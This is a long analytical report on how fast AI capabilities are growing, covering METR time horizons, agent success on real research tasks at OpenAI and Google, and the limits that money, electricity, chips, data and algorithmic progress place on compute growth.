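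The two-part model predicted that growth would flatten from July 2026, but both it and the exponential model it was meant to replace were wrong well before then. Starting from GPT-5's time horizon of 2 hours 18 minutes in August 2025, a seven-month doubling time gives about seven hours for July 2026. Opus 4.6 had probably passed that level in February. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that most forecasters of the previous 18 months, including himself, had expected slower progress than occurred. Those who expected faster progress were mostly AI company leaders, and they overestimated it only slightly.

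None of this rules out a plateau. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, accepts that every exponential eventually flattens ("sigmoid" is another name for an S-curve). Airspeed records, for example, rose through several generations of engine and then stopped at about 3,500 kilometres an hour, because nobody had enough reason to pay for the next one. But he criticizes predictions of when growth will flatten. Solar power forecasters predicted year after year that installations were about to level off, but installations kept growing. METR doesn't fit S-curves to its data for a related reason, which is that when only the early part of the curve is available, small differences in the measurements produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

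Alexander proposes Lindy's Law as a default for people who claim no understanding of what drives AI progress. This is the expectation that a trend will continue for about as long as it has already lasted. If it has lasted T years, the chance that it continues for at least another s years is T / (T + s). He dates the present era of AI from 2019, so T is seven, and the chance that the trend ends within two years is 2/9, or 22 percent.

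The estimate depends heavily on which trend is used. The faster pace dates only from April 2024, which makes T about 2.7 years and the chance of a break within two years about 43 percent. Even on Alexander's rule, the recent pace is much less likely to last than growth of some kind. He also considers the rule a last resort, since people who know how fast developers can build data centres or improve algorithms should use that knowledge instead.

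### Real work at OpenAI and Google

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. They are self-contained, a program can grade them, and a single mistake rarely ruins an attempt. Kwa and colleagues rated the tasks for messiness, and Nathan Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that no model in their study succeeded on more than 30 percent of the messier half. He also objects to how METR timed people on the tasks. It recruited them largely through its staff's professional contacts, got roughly three successful attempts per task, and paid them by the hour, with bonuses for speed. METR's uncertainty ranges don't account for error in these human times.

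If all the task times were wrong by the same factor, the growth rate would be unaffected. Witkin argues that specialists would reduce the times for long tasks more than for short ones, which would mean true growth is slower. METR's own review of 50 recorded attempts, which he quotes, is evidence against this, because the times for short tasks are overstated too. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

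AI capability has grown far faster than 20 percent a year, even after a large correction for possible errors in task times. GPT-4's horizon in March 2023 was 3.5 minutes, and Opus 4.6's in February 2026 was 12 hours, about 205 times as long. Suppose the times for short tasks are right and those for long tasks are 18 times too long, the largest gap METR found between its contractors and its own staff. Horizons would still have grown elevenfold in three years, more than doubling each year.

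Real work is a harder test for AI agents than benchmarks are. OpenAI and Google have published how often agents succeed at tasks their own staff give them, grouped by how long the tasks would take a person. In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), Ramez Naam calculated the task length at which agents succeed 80 percent of the time. After adjusting for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools, he got about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates derived from the ECI and METR's data are roughly six hours for Google, or 41 times as long, and nine hours for OpenAI, or 33 times as long. Naam adds that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly between June and October than those trends predict.

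If the 33-fold gap in length stayed constant, real work would run only a year and a half behind the benchmark, because a factor of 33 is about five doublings, which take that long at METR's latest pace. Part of the gap was also predictable, because METR's times are for people new to the job. The claim about growth is more serious, and OpenAI's own figures allow a rough check of it. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reports that between March and October 2026, agents' success without help rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks of two to four hours and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours.

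METR's formula can turn these percentages into time horizons. The formula has two unknowns, the 50 percent horizon h and the slope β. Each month's two success rates are enough to solve for both, assuming a typical task takes 2.8 hours in the first group and 5.7 hours in the second (the geometric midpoints).

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Rate of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope β | 1.0 | 0.66 | |
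| Horizon at 50 percent success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | Doubles every 5 months |
| Horizon at 80 percent success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | About 55 percent a year |

The length of real research tasks that agents could complete with 50 percent success grew nearly as fast as it did for benchmark tasks. At 80 percent success it hardly grew, which supports Naam, and the October figure is close to his. The two results differ because success rates now fall more gradually as tasks get longer, since agents became much better at long tasks without becoming dependable on short ones. METR has not seen this on its own tasks, where it describes the 50 and 80 percent trends as very similar.

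The 80 percent row is sensitive to small errors, though. It extends a curve from tasks that take several hours down to tasks that take 15 minutes, and rounding in OpenAI's percentages alone could move the growth rate from zero to more than a doubling each year. The 50 percent row is much less sensitive.

Both rows also depend on which tasks researchers give the agents. OpenAI warned that changes in those tasks may explain part of the improvement, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). The figures overstate growth if researchers learned which jobs suit agents, and understate it if researchers began to hand over harder jobs of the same length. OpenAI's earlier report from September, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), did find researchers delegating higher-level work. In that report, an AI classifier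 judged whether agents had succeeded, and people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. Success also varies by type of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users.

Richard Hanania, in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, uses Naam's chart to argue against extrapolating METR and ECI trends to a sudden transformation. Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, had already objected that success half the time is a low bar. How much that matters depends on the consequences of a failure. If a researcher can quickly see that an agent's code doesn't run, a 50 percent success rate is useful and the fast trend is the relevant one. The 80 percent trend is a better guide when a mistake does a lot of damage or is hard to spot, and even 80 percent may be too low.

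### The rates compared with 10 to 20 percent

Of the measured growth rates, only the rate for reliable success on real research tasks could plausibly be as low as 10 to 20 percent a year, and that rate is the least certain.

| Measure | Period | Change per year | Compared with 10 to 20 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best ECI score | Since September 2024 | About 14 points | No meaningful percentage |
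| METR time horizon, 50 percent success | 2019 to 2025 | About 3.6-fold | Above |
| METR time horizon, 50 percent success | 2023 to 2025 | About 7-fold (range 5 to 11) | Above |
| METR time horizon, latest estimate | November 2026 | About 10-fold | Above |
| Best ARC-AGI-3 score, standard setup | March to November 2026 | From under 1 to 79 percent in eight months | Above, but close to its ceiling |
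| OpenAI research tasks, 50 percent success | March to October 2026 | About 5-fold | Above |
| OpenAI research tasks, 80 percent success | March to October 2026 | About 1.6-fold, but possibly none or more than 2-fold | Probably above, but could be within or below |

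## How long can computing power keep growing?

AI's computing power can probably at least double every year until about 2030. By then, spending on AI chips and data centres will be too large a share of the economy to keep growing at its present rate. Computing power could still grow much faster than the economy for perhaps another decade, because each dollar buys more computation every year.

### Current growth rates

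Training compute for the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent range of four to six, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a set of statistics from November 2026. Everything else that goes into AI's computing power is growing more slowly. The figures below are all Epoch AI's, with some doubling times converted to yearly rates or the reverse.

| Quantity | Growth each year | Doubling time | Period |
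|---|---|---|---|
| Compute of the largest training runs | 5-fold | 5 months | Since 2020 |
| Compute at the largest data centre | 3.3-fold | 7 months | Since August 2024 |
| World's AI computing capacity | 2.6-fold | 9 months | Latest year |
| Compute of the AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5-fold | 9 months | Since 2024 |
| Power capacity of the largest data centre | 2.3-fold | 10 months | Since mid-2024 |
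| Capital spending by five big technology companies | 1.7-fold | 16 months | 2023 to early 2026 |
| Computation per dollar spent on AI chips | 1.5-fold | 20 months | 2023 to 2025 |

The fivefold figure rests mostly on older models. Companies rarely disclose their training compute any more, and the largest run Epoch AI knows of is still Grok 4's, from 2025. The companies' total compute gives a rough check on the figure. OpenAI's data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year, after allowing for better chips. Anthropic's spending on compute is also growing fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. These totals include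 compute used to serve customers, so training compute may have grown faster or slower.

Growth in chip supply has already slowed once. The total computing power of new chips grew about sixfold in 2023, just after ChatGPT set off the AI boom, and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. There are signs of further slowing, but Epoch AI does not find them statistically significant, and they may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

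### Spending, cheaper computation and longer runs

A developer can increase training compute by using more hardware at once, by getting more computation for each dollar, or by running the hardware for longer. Epoch AI's estimates fit together roughly like this:

5 ≈ 2.5 × 1.5 × 1.4

The 1.5 is the yearly growth in computation per dollar, and the 1.4 is the growth in how long a run lasts. The 2.5 is the growth in the value of the hardware a run uses at one time. It equals the growth in the cost of a run, 3.5-fold a year, divided by 1.4, since a longer run also costs more. More hardware therefore accounts for over half the growth. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) likewise found that training compute grew mainly because supercomputers got larger. The largest now have more than 100,000 chips and use as much power as a medium-sized city.

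Longer runs account for about a fifth of the growth on these figures. Epoch AI puts their share at about a third since 2018. Either way, that contribution is due to end soon, because a developer who starts later can use better chips and better methods. Suppose a run has to finish by a certain date and keeps the chips and methods it started with. If chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate r, a run of length T delivers effective compute in proportion to

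T × e^(−rT)

The best length for a training run is 1/r, where r is the combined rate at which chips and training methods improve. If chips improve by 49 percent a year and the compute that methods need falls by two-thirds each year, r is ln(1.49 × 3), or about 1.5, and the best length is eight months. Epoch AI puts the limit at about nine months and expects the longest runs to reach it around 2027, with a range of 2025 to 2029.

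Competition may limit the length of training runs sooner. Sevilla and Edelman, two Epoch AI researchers, argued in a 2025 podcast that runs of three to six months were about right, because a company also needs time to turn the trained model into a product. If runs stopped getting longer, they expected the yearly growth in training compute to fall from fivefold to between 2.5- and 3-fold within two years, or perhaps three. Developers could delay this slowdown by training on whole clusters of chips instead of parts of them, but Edelman doubted that they would.

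Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, from the same year, projected that training compute would keep growing at a faster rate, four- to fivefold a year, until 2030, when the largest models would take about 10^29 operations. The slower rate of 2.5- to 3-fold a year is also enough to reach about that size. Starting from Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 operations in July 2025, it brings the largest runs to between 0.8 and 2.1 × 10^29 by the end of 2030. Sevilla and Edelman expected 10^29 by then too.

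### Money

Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Oracle and Google's parent, Alphabet, pay for much of the world's AI infrastructure. From 2023 to early 2026, their capital spending grew about 70 percent a year, while the cash from their operations grew about 23 percent. Epoch AI calculated that spending would overtake cash from operations around the third quarter of 2026. According to Advisor Perspectives (2026), this happened a quarter earlier. Amazon's free cash flow, which is what remains after capital spending, fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in a year, The Next Web (2026) reports. On current trends, free cash flow would reach zero at Alphabet in early 2027, at Meta later that year and at Microsoft in 2028.

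A company that runs out of free cash can keep building by drawing on savings, borrowing or selling shares. All five companies are still profitable. The cost of a data centre counts against profits gradually over its life, though the builder pays it at the start.

Lenders have so far been willing to finance this growth. Anthropic announced a $50 billion investment in American computing infrastructure in November 2025, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind the project. Of this, $34.5 billion is for more than a gigawatt of TPUs, Google's own AI chips. A special-purpose company borrows this money, buys the machines and leases them to Anthropic for five years. If Anthropic stops paying, lenders can recover money from the machines, and Broadcom, which supplies the chips, covers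 most of any remaining loss on $30 billion of the debt. Investors lent the other $4.5 billion without Broadcom's protection, at 8.5 percent interest, compared with 5.75 percent for most of the protected debt. The remaining $15.2 billion pays for five data centres, and Google covers part of the risk.

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit. That seems right for the next year or two, but the example is less reassuring about later years. Most of the lenders wanted a guarantee from a supplier that profits from the deal, and no supplier can guarantee unlimited amounts. The sums involved are also small compared with worldwide capital spending on AI, which was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026. Anthropic's revenue was running at $47 billion a year in May, and OpenAI's at over $40 billion in August (You and Bye, 2026, *An update on AI's most important number*).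 Their combined revenue is about a tenth of that spending, although much of the infrastructure serves other companies. If revenue stops growing quickly, lenders will have much less reason to fund the next round.

Some people in the industry think capital is already the tighter constraint. The Information bases this case on Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's estimate that a gigawatt of capacity can cost $50 billion, and on a McKinsey projection that data centres could need 156 gigawatts by 2030. It puts the total investment at nearly $7 trillion. At Epoch AI's lower estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, 156 gigawatts would cost $5.9 trillion.

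The size of the economy gives a rough date for the limit on growth in computing power. AI capital spending is almost 1 percent of world output. If it keeps growing 70 percent a year while output grows 3 percent, it will pass 10 percent of output in early 2031. *AI in 2030* cites an economic model in which investing that much makes sense, but the model assumes that a large enough training run could automate all work. Unless that assumption holds, spending growth has to slow before then. It probably won't slow much before 2028, because companies have already planned and priced the clusters that open by that year.

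### Electricity and construction time

A one-gigawatt data centre uses about as much power as a million American homes. AI worldwide draws tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York State's power use, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

*AI in 2030* projected that AI's power use would grow 1.6-fold a year and reach 1.2 percent of the world's electricity by 2030. That share now looks low. The world uses roughly 3,500 gigawatts on average, so 1.2 percent would be 40 to 50 gigawatts, allowing for growth in demand by 2030. OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts supported the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 chips. At the same ratio, the roughly 16 million in operation worldwide at the end of 2025 needed about 18 gigawatts. Even at 1.6-fold growth, AI would pass the 2030 projection in 2027 or 2028, or somewhat later because chips don't always run at full power. Builders have evidently found more electricity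 than Epoch AI had expected in 2025.

Power also does not need to grow as fast as compute. Epoch AI finds that at the largest site, compute has doubled every seven months and power has doubled every ten. Compute per watt has therefore risen by about 40 percent a year.

*AI in 2030* found no electricity shortage that would stop training compute from growing before 2030, partly because developers can spread a training run over several sites. Power is already scarce locally, so a site with a large grid connection and permits is worth far more than an empty field. This is one reason Anthropic's five data centres have several different developers. Local shortages raise costs and determine where companies build. Whether they could stop the growth after 2030 depends on how fast utilities and governments add supply, and nobody has good evidence yet on how fast that will be.

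A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. This delays growth but does not cap it, because companies can build many sites at once. However, they have to predict demand about two years ahead. A company that wants its compute to triple every year has to start work today on enough capacity for nine times its present compute. Sites that companies began in late 2026 will mostly open in late 2028, even if investors have lost interest by then.

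The largest site now is Colossus 2 in Memphis, which belongs to SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028. If the largest site's capacity doubled every seven months from November 2026, it would reach about 6 million by then. Unless another site overtakes Hyperion, the largest site's capacity will grow more slowly than it has since 2024.

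### Chips

The evidence that a limit is already constraining growth is strongest for chip supply. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the number of tokens the world's chips can process is growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand appears to be growing about tenfold. The price of renting an AI chip for an hour rose by about 30 percent in early 2026, even though chips were getting cheaper relative to their performance.

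The shortage is mainly of memory and packaging capacity rather than processors. Epoch AI found that the bottlenecks in 2025 were high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy, and advanced packaging, which joins memory and processor into one unit. Memory now makes up 63 percent of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from 52 percent in early 2024. A July 2026 Federal Reserve note also describes high-bandwidth memory as a binding constraint. Two Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory and about 70 percent of all DRAM, the broader type of memory it belongs to.

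Some manufacturers are expanding quickly. The computing power of the TPUs that Broadcom ships doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. So the shortage slows growth without stopping it, and the 2.5-fold yearly growth in new chips already includes that slowdown.

The leading developers can increase their computing power faster than the world's supply grows for a while by taking a larger share of it. At the end of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories at Google and Meta probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent. In an example from Epoch AI, these two start with 20 percent and quadruple their compute each year while the world's total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 percent in five. After that, their compute can't grow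 much faster than the world's total.

The same arithmetic applies to training runs. The largest run in 2025 used about 2.5 percent of the world's AI chips while it was running. If the computing used by the largest run grows fivefold a year, the world's stock of AI chips grows 2.6-fold a year, and runs don't get longer, a single run would need every AI chip in the world by 2031. Fivefold growth would therefore have to end by then, even if money and electricity were plentiful.

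### Data

A shortage of data could make extra chips much less useful, though it wouldn't prevent anyone from buying them. Datasets for training language models have been growing 2.7-fold a year. *AI in 2030* estimates the stock of public human-written text at between 10^14 and 10^15 tokens, and projects that the largest models could use all of it before 2030, possibly before 2027.

Adding images, video and audio might increase the stock of training data tenfold, enough for a little over two more years at the current rate of growth. Developers can also have models generate training data. To train its reasoning model R1, the Chinese company DeepSeek started from problems and answers totaling tens of millions of tokens and produced trillions of tokens of attempted solutions. In early 2024, OpenAI's models were already generating about 100 billion tokens a day for all purposes, or 36 trillion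 a year, which is between 4 and 36 percent of the estimated stock of human text.

Generated data, like reinforcement learning in general, works best where a program can check the answers. Epoch AI's researchers expected this data to be enough to keep compute growing until 2030, and progress in 2026 has not contradicted them. They were less sure that it would help with other work, where a model must judge the answers. A data shortage is therefore more likely to make progress uneven across subjects than to stop it on a particular date.

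### Can compute outgrow the economy?

Amodei's figure of 10 to 20 percent economic growth comes from his argument to Patel that compute can't triple every year forever. While AI is a small part of the economy, spending on it can grow much faster than output because money can be moved from other uses. As AI's share grows, less money is left to move. If compute came to dominate output, it could grow only as fast as output does.

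Suppose spending on AI compute starts at 1 percent of world output, about its actual level in 2026, and triples every year. If output grows at an annual rate g, spending equals the whole of output after

ln(100) / ln(3 / (1 + g)) years

Spending on computers would equal the world's entire output in 4.2 years if output doesn't grow, 4.6 years if it grows 10 percent a year and just over 5 years if it grows 20 percent. Faster economic growth would therefore delay this only slightly. The real limit would come earlier, because nobody could spend all of the world's output on computers.

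This calculation assumes that spending must grow as fast as compute, but AI chips have delivered about 49 percent more performance per dollar each year, so tripling compute only requires spending to double. Spending would then take 7.6 years to equal all output with 10 percent economic growth, and 8.9 years with 20 percent. It would pass a tenth of output in about half that time. Epoch AI reaches a similar conclusion using a different method. Once the leading developers can no longer increase their share of the world's chips, fourfold annual growth in their compute would require total AI spending to more than double every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks that is possible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

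Amodei's cap therefore applies to spending. If spending has reached its largest sustainable share of output and grows only with the economy, the compute that companies buy each year still grows by

(1 + g) × (1 + p) − 1

where p is the yearly improvement in computation per dollar. The table uses two values for p: the 49 percent that Epoch AI measured for 2023 to 2025, and the 30 percent average in *AI in 2030*.

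| Economic growth each year | Growth in compute at 49 percent | Growth in compute at 30 percent | Increase over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 percent | 53 percent | 34 percent | 19 to 72 times |
| 10 percent | 64 percent | 43 percent | 36 to 140 times |
| 20 percent | 79 percent | 56 percent | 85 to 334 times |

An economy that grows 10 percent a year is 2.6 times as large after ten years, but its yearly purchases of compute are at least 36 times as large. Compute can far outgrow the economy for as long as chips keep improving. If chips improve by 49 percent a year, spending on compute would have to fall by about a fifth to a quarter every year for purchases of compute to grow only 10 to 20 percent a year.

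The 49 percent figure is uncertain, with a 90 percent range of 36 to 66 percent. Performance per dollar rose only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. But the rate over a longer period is also 49 percent a year, based on Nvidia's GB300, from 2025, which delivers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as its P100 did in 2016.

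These figures are for peak performance, and slow memory can keep a chip well below its peak. The figures also leave out buildings and power equipment, which don't improve as chips do. This omission matters less than it might seem, because a site's cost depends largely on its power capacity, and each watt supports more compute every year.

Chips can't improve indefinitely. *AI in 2030* cites a theoretical analysis that leaves room for at least a 50-fold improvement. If performance per dollar improved by the same factor, the gains would last about 10 years at 49 percent a year or 15 years at 30 percent, ending somewhere between 2035 and 2040. After that, unless someone develops a different kind of hardware, compute will grow only as fast as spending on it, and Amodei's cap will apply to both.

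## How much of the growth comes from better algorithms, and can that continue?

Better algorithms and data probably account for around half of the recent growth in effective compute. The largest training runs use about five times as much compute each year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) estimates that the compute needed for a given result also falls each year, with a best guess of about tenfold and a range of twofold to fiftyfold. On a logarithmic scale, efficiency then contributes 59 percent of the growth at the best guess and 30 to 71 percent across the range. The gains can probably continue, but they are likely to slow if growth in compute slows.

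### From a ratio to a yearly rate

Suppose one developer reaches a certain score with compute C₁, and t years later another reaches it with a smaller amount, C₂. The yearly gain in efficiency is

(C₁ / C₂)^(1/t)

Scher (2025), in *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, compares two of Alibaba's Qwen models. The newer one came out 7.5 months after the older, took about a tenth of the training compute and scored higher, which implies algorithmic progress of at least 40-fold a year. But the newer model takes more compute to run because it writes much longer answers, which offsets some of the savings in training.

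Estimating algorithmic progress from a single pair of models can give absurd results. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and it performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. Ho and colleagues warn that carelessly annualizing this difference would give an efficiency gain of 5^12, or 244 million-fold, a year. More likely, xAI had used more compute than it needed.

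Scher therefore looked at many models. For each of a series of scores on an index of ten benchmarks, he fitted a line through the models that had reached that score with less compute than any before them. The median line showed a gain of 16-fold a year and a weighted average gave about 60-fold, but individual lines ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold.

Ho and colleagues' main method starts from a formula:

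capability = k × log(training compute) + b

Here k is the gain from extra compute, and b reflects the quality of a developer's algorithms and data. They estimated k from twelve of Meta's Llama models, since each generation comes in several sizes that Meta trained in much the same way. They then used k to work out b for every other model. Dividing the yearly rise in b by k gives the equivalent saving in compute, about sixfold a year. The range was 2-fold to 50-fold, mostly because twelve models are too few to estimate k precisely.

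### Why the estimates differ

The standard figure for algorithmic progress used to be threefold a year, from the 2024 paper *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, which studied 2012 to 2023. That figure covers only *pre-training*, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Much recent progress has come from *post-training*, the later stages that include reinforcement learning. Epoch AI found that, at least on some benchmarks, reasoning models were as big an improvement as the Transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. The gain on those benchmarks was equivalent to using about ten times as much pre-training compute.

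Newer estimates include some of the benefits of post-training but little of the compute it takes, because companies rarely disclose that amount. Scher thinks the omission is small for most of the models he studied, but it may matter more for the latest ones.

Scher also separates catching up with a known result from advancing the frontier. Followers have an advantage because they can use *distillation*, which means training a small model on the output of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of the original model's performance with 3 percent of its training compute. That 3 percent excludes the compute used to train the original, which DistilBERT depended on. Scher's 16-fold to 60-fold estimate is a rate of catching up. The frontier rate is harder to measure, because doing so directly would require training a huge model with outdated methods.

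Both kinds of estimate have other biases. Later models may score well partly because developers trained them for the benchmarks. The 2024 paper also wrongly assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill of MIT argued that this error could have made its estimate of growth as much as nine times too high.

Experiments avoid some of these problems because researchers can change one thing at a time. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) took a small modern Transformer, removed its improvements one by one and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most saved less than half the compute. Together with the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the Transformer, the improvements made training 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7 times, so the improvements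 partly overlap. Even with generous allowances for what the researchers didn't test, the total was under 100-fold, compared with 22,000-fold in the 2024 paper.

Scale explains much of the difference. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending this trend to the training runs of 2023 gives a 352-fold gap. A 2022 finding about how to divide compute between a larger model and more data contributed another 3.7-fold gain, and it also matters more in large runs. Smaller improvements bring the total to about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. On this account, the Transformer and the 2022 finding produced 88 percent of the gain (on a logarithmic scale), and much of what looked like a steady flow of new ideas came from using these two innovations at ever larger scale.

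The LSTM experiments stopped below 10^17 operations, so the 2023 figure is an extrapolation to runs about 100,000 times larger. But the finding also shows that any single growth rate depends on which model is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of modern models that use the same algorithm and ever more compute. Their efficiency rises 63 percent a year relative to an LSTM but stays at twice that of a slightly simpler Transformer.

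Better data is the other large contributor. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models using combinations of the published methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together they made it about 15 times as efficient over the six years, or 1.57 times as efficient each year.

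Small models may gain more from carefully filtered data than large ones do, because they have less capacity to waste on poor text. Patel and Han also think their figures undervalue the work on model design. Much of that work kept very large training runs from breaking down, a benefit that can't be measured in experiments with small models.

| Estimate | What it covers | Efficiency gain each year |
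|---|---|---|
| 2024 paper | Pre-training, 2012 to 2023 | 3-fold |
| Ho and colleagues, main method | Mostly pre-training | 6-fold (2 to 50) |
| Ho and colleagues, direct comparison of models | Mostly pre-training | 10-fold (2 to 400) |
| Scher, overall judgement | Catching up, with some benefits of post-training | 20-fold (2 to 200) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Small experiments, extended to the scale of 2023 | 2.1-fold |
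| Patel and Han | Small experiments on pre-training, 2019 to 2025 | 1.6-fold |
| Epoch AI, best guess | All training | 10-fold (2 to 50) |

The two lowest figures come from experiments that leave out post-training, and the highest comes from catching up. Even the lowest, 57 percent a year, is far above 10 to 20 percent.

### The falling price of a given score

Efficiency gains also make AI cheaper to use. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching fixed scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. That cost fell 47 percent a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question with one of OpenAI's o3 models. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

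The price falls fastest just after a model first reaches a given score, by 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest this is because companies can briefly charge extra for a new capability before competitors match it.

Earlier estimates were often higher. Epoch AI's *LLM inference price trends* found that the price per token fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year. But newer models tend to use more tokens for each answer, so the cost of an answer falls more slowly.

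Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the cost of reaching a given score fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. They tried to remove the effect of competition by looking at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Many companies sell access to the same model, so none can charge much more than its costs. After also removing the effect of cheaper hardware, they attributed a fall of about threefold a year to better algorithms.

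Nobody has divided Roodman and Bye's 13-fold fall in price in the same way. If algorithms contributed threefold here too, and chips about 1.5-fold, competition and everything else would account for roughly another threefold. Competition is strong. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all cut or froze their prices within six weeks in 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*. Some of the fall may also come from subsidy, since investors cover AI companies' losses.

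The cost of reaching an old score could fall 13-fold a year even if the best models stopped improving, so it doesn't measure progress at the frontier. *The Price of Progress* found that the cost of running the best models, by contrast, rises 3-fold to 18-fold a year, because they are larger and reason for longer. About half of the progress on the science test was associated with higher spending on inference, but the share was much smaller for mathematics and programming.

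Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, similarly found that the length of tasks models could complete doubled about every three months, even under strict limits on cost. That suggests higher inference spending isn't the main cause of the growth in task length. However, the tasks that models complete may be unusually cheap for their length.

### Diminishing returns to research

Research has diminishing returns when each further gain takes more work than the last. Researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, and later ones take more people and more experiments. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, apply a standard economic model of this to AI:

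dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is algorithmic efficiency and E is the amount of research input. The exponent β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find as efficiency rises, and λ sets how much extra input speeds up the work. If β were zero, a constant research budget would raise efficiency by the same percentage every year. When β is above zero, growth on a constant budget slows down. To keep efficiency growing at a steady rate, the research input has to grow steadily too, and in the long run

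growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E

The growth rates here are continuous. Whitfill and colleagues use an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI, so doubling the research input eventually makes efficiency a little less than twice as high.

Suppose that λ is 1 and that research input has quadrupled every year, raising efficiency about 3.7-fold a year. If input then stayed constant, efficiency would rise 7-fold over the next five years and 13-fold over ten. If input had kept quadrupling, the 13-fold gain would have taken about two years. Five years after the freeze, efficiency would be growing 18 percent a year.

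AI shows signs of such diminishing returns. OpenAI's staff has grown about 1.6-fold a year and its compute about fourfold. If ideas had not become harder to find, efficiency growth should have accelerated enormously, but no estimate shows such an acceleration. Data has also become expensive. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on it, and that one supplier, Surge AI, had over $1 billion in revenue.

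Estimates since 2023, however, are mostly higher than the earlier threefold estimate. Progress may have sped up, but this is hard to confirm because the newer figures also include some gains from post-training. Reasoning models show that a single idea can still bring a very large gain, decades into the field's history.

The strength of diminishing returns also depends on what counts as research input. If efficiency grows threefold a year and only staff matters, λ/β comes out at 2.3. If only compute matters, it is 0.8. With efficiency growing tenfold, the figures are 4.9 and 1.7. The same record can therefore suggest generous returns or poor ones. (The difference becomes critical if AI systems can take over the research.)

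### What happens if compute growth slows?

Some researchers think compute is the most important input to finding better algorithms. New methods have to be tested, and small tests can mislead. Alex Paino, who helped to train GPT-4.5, has described many ideas that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Conversely, training a model to reason would probably have been a waste of time on GPT-2, but it works very well on larger models. Gundlach and colleagues add that if the biggest gains appear only at large scale, a limit on compute would make them harder to discover as well as to use.

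The opposing case rests on gains that need no extra compute. Patel and Han's 12-fold gain from better data came at a fixed compute budget. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI observes that capabilities improved in the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data explains this more easily than scale does.

That evidence weakens the link with the size of the final training run, but not the link with experiments. OpenAI's total compute kept growing while GPT-5 was in development, so its researchers could run far more experiments. The gains from data may also have a limit. Most of the datasets that Patel and Han used are selections from the same collection of web pages, and filtering can't improve a fixed collection forever. Synthetic data might allow further gains, but Patel and Han did not test it.

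Whitfill and colleagues take the first side. In their model, compute for experiments is the only research input, so halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rates of algorithmic efficiency and time horizons. When they include researchers as a second input, the growth rate of time horizons falls by about 45 percent instead of 50. They checked that time horizons rise steadily with training compute within two families of models, but they did not test their assumption that research itself depends on compute.

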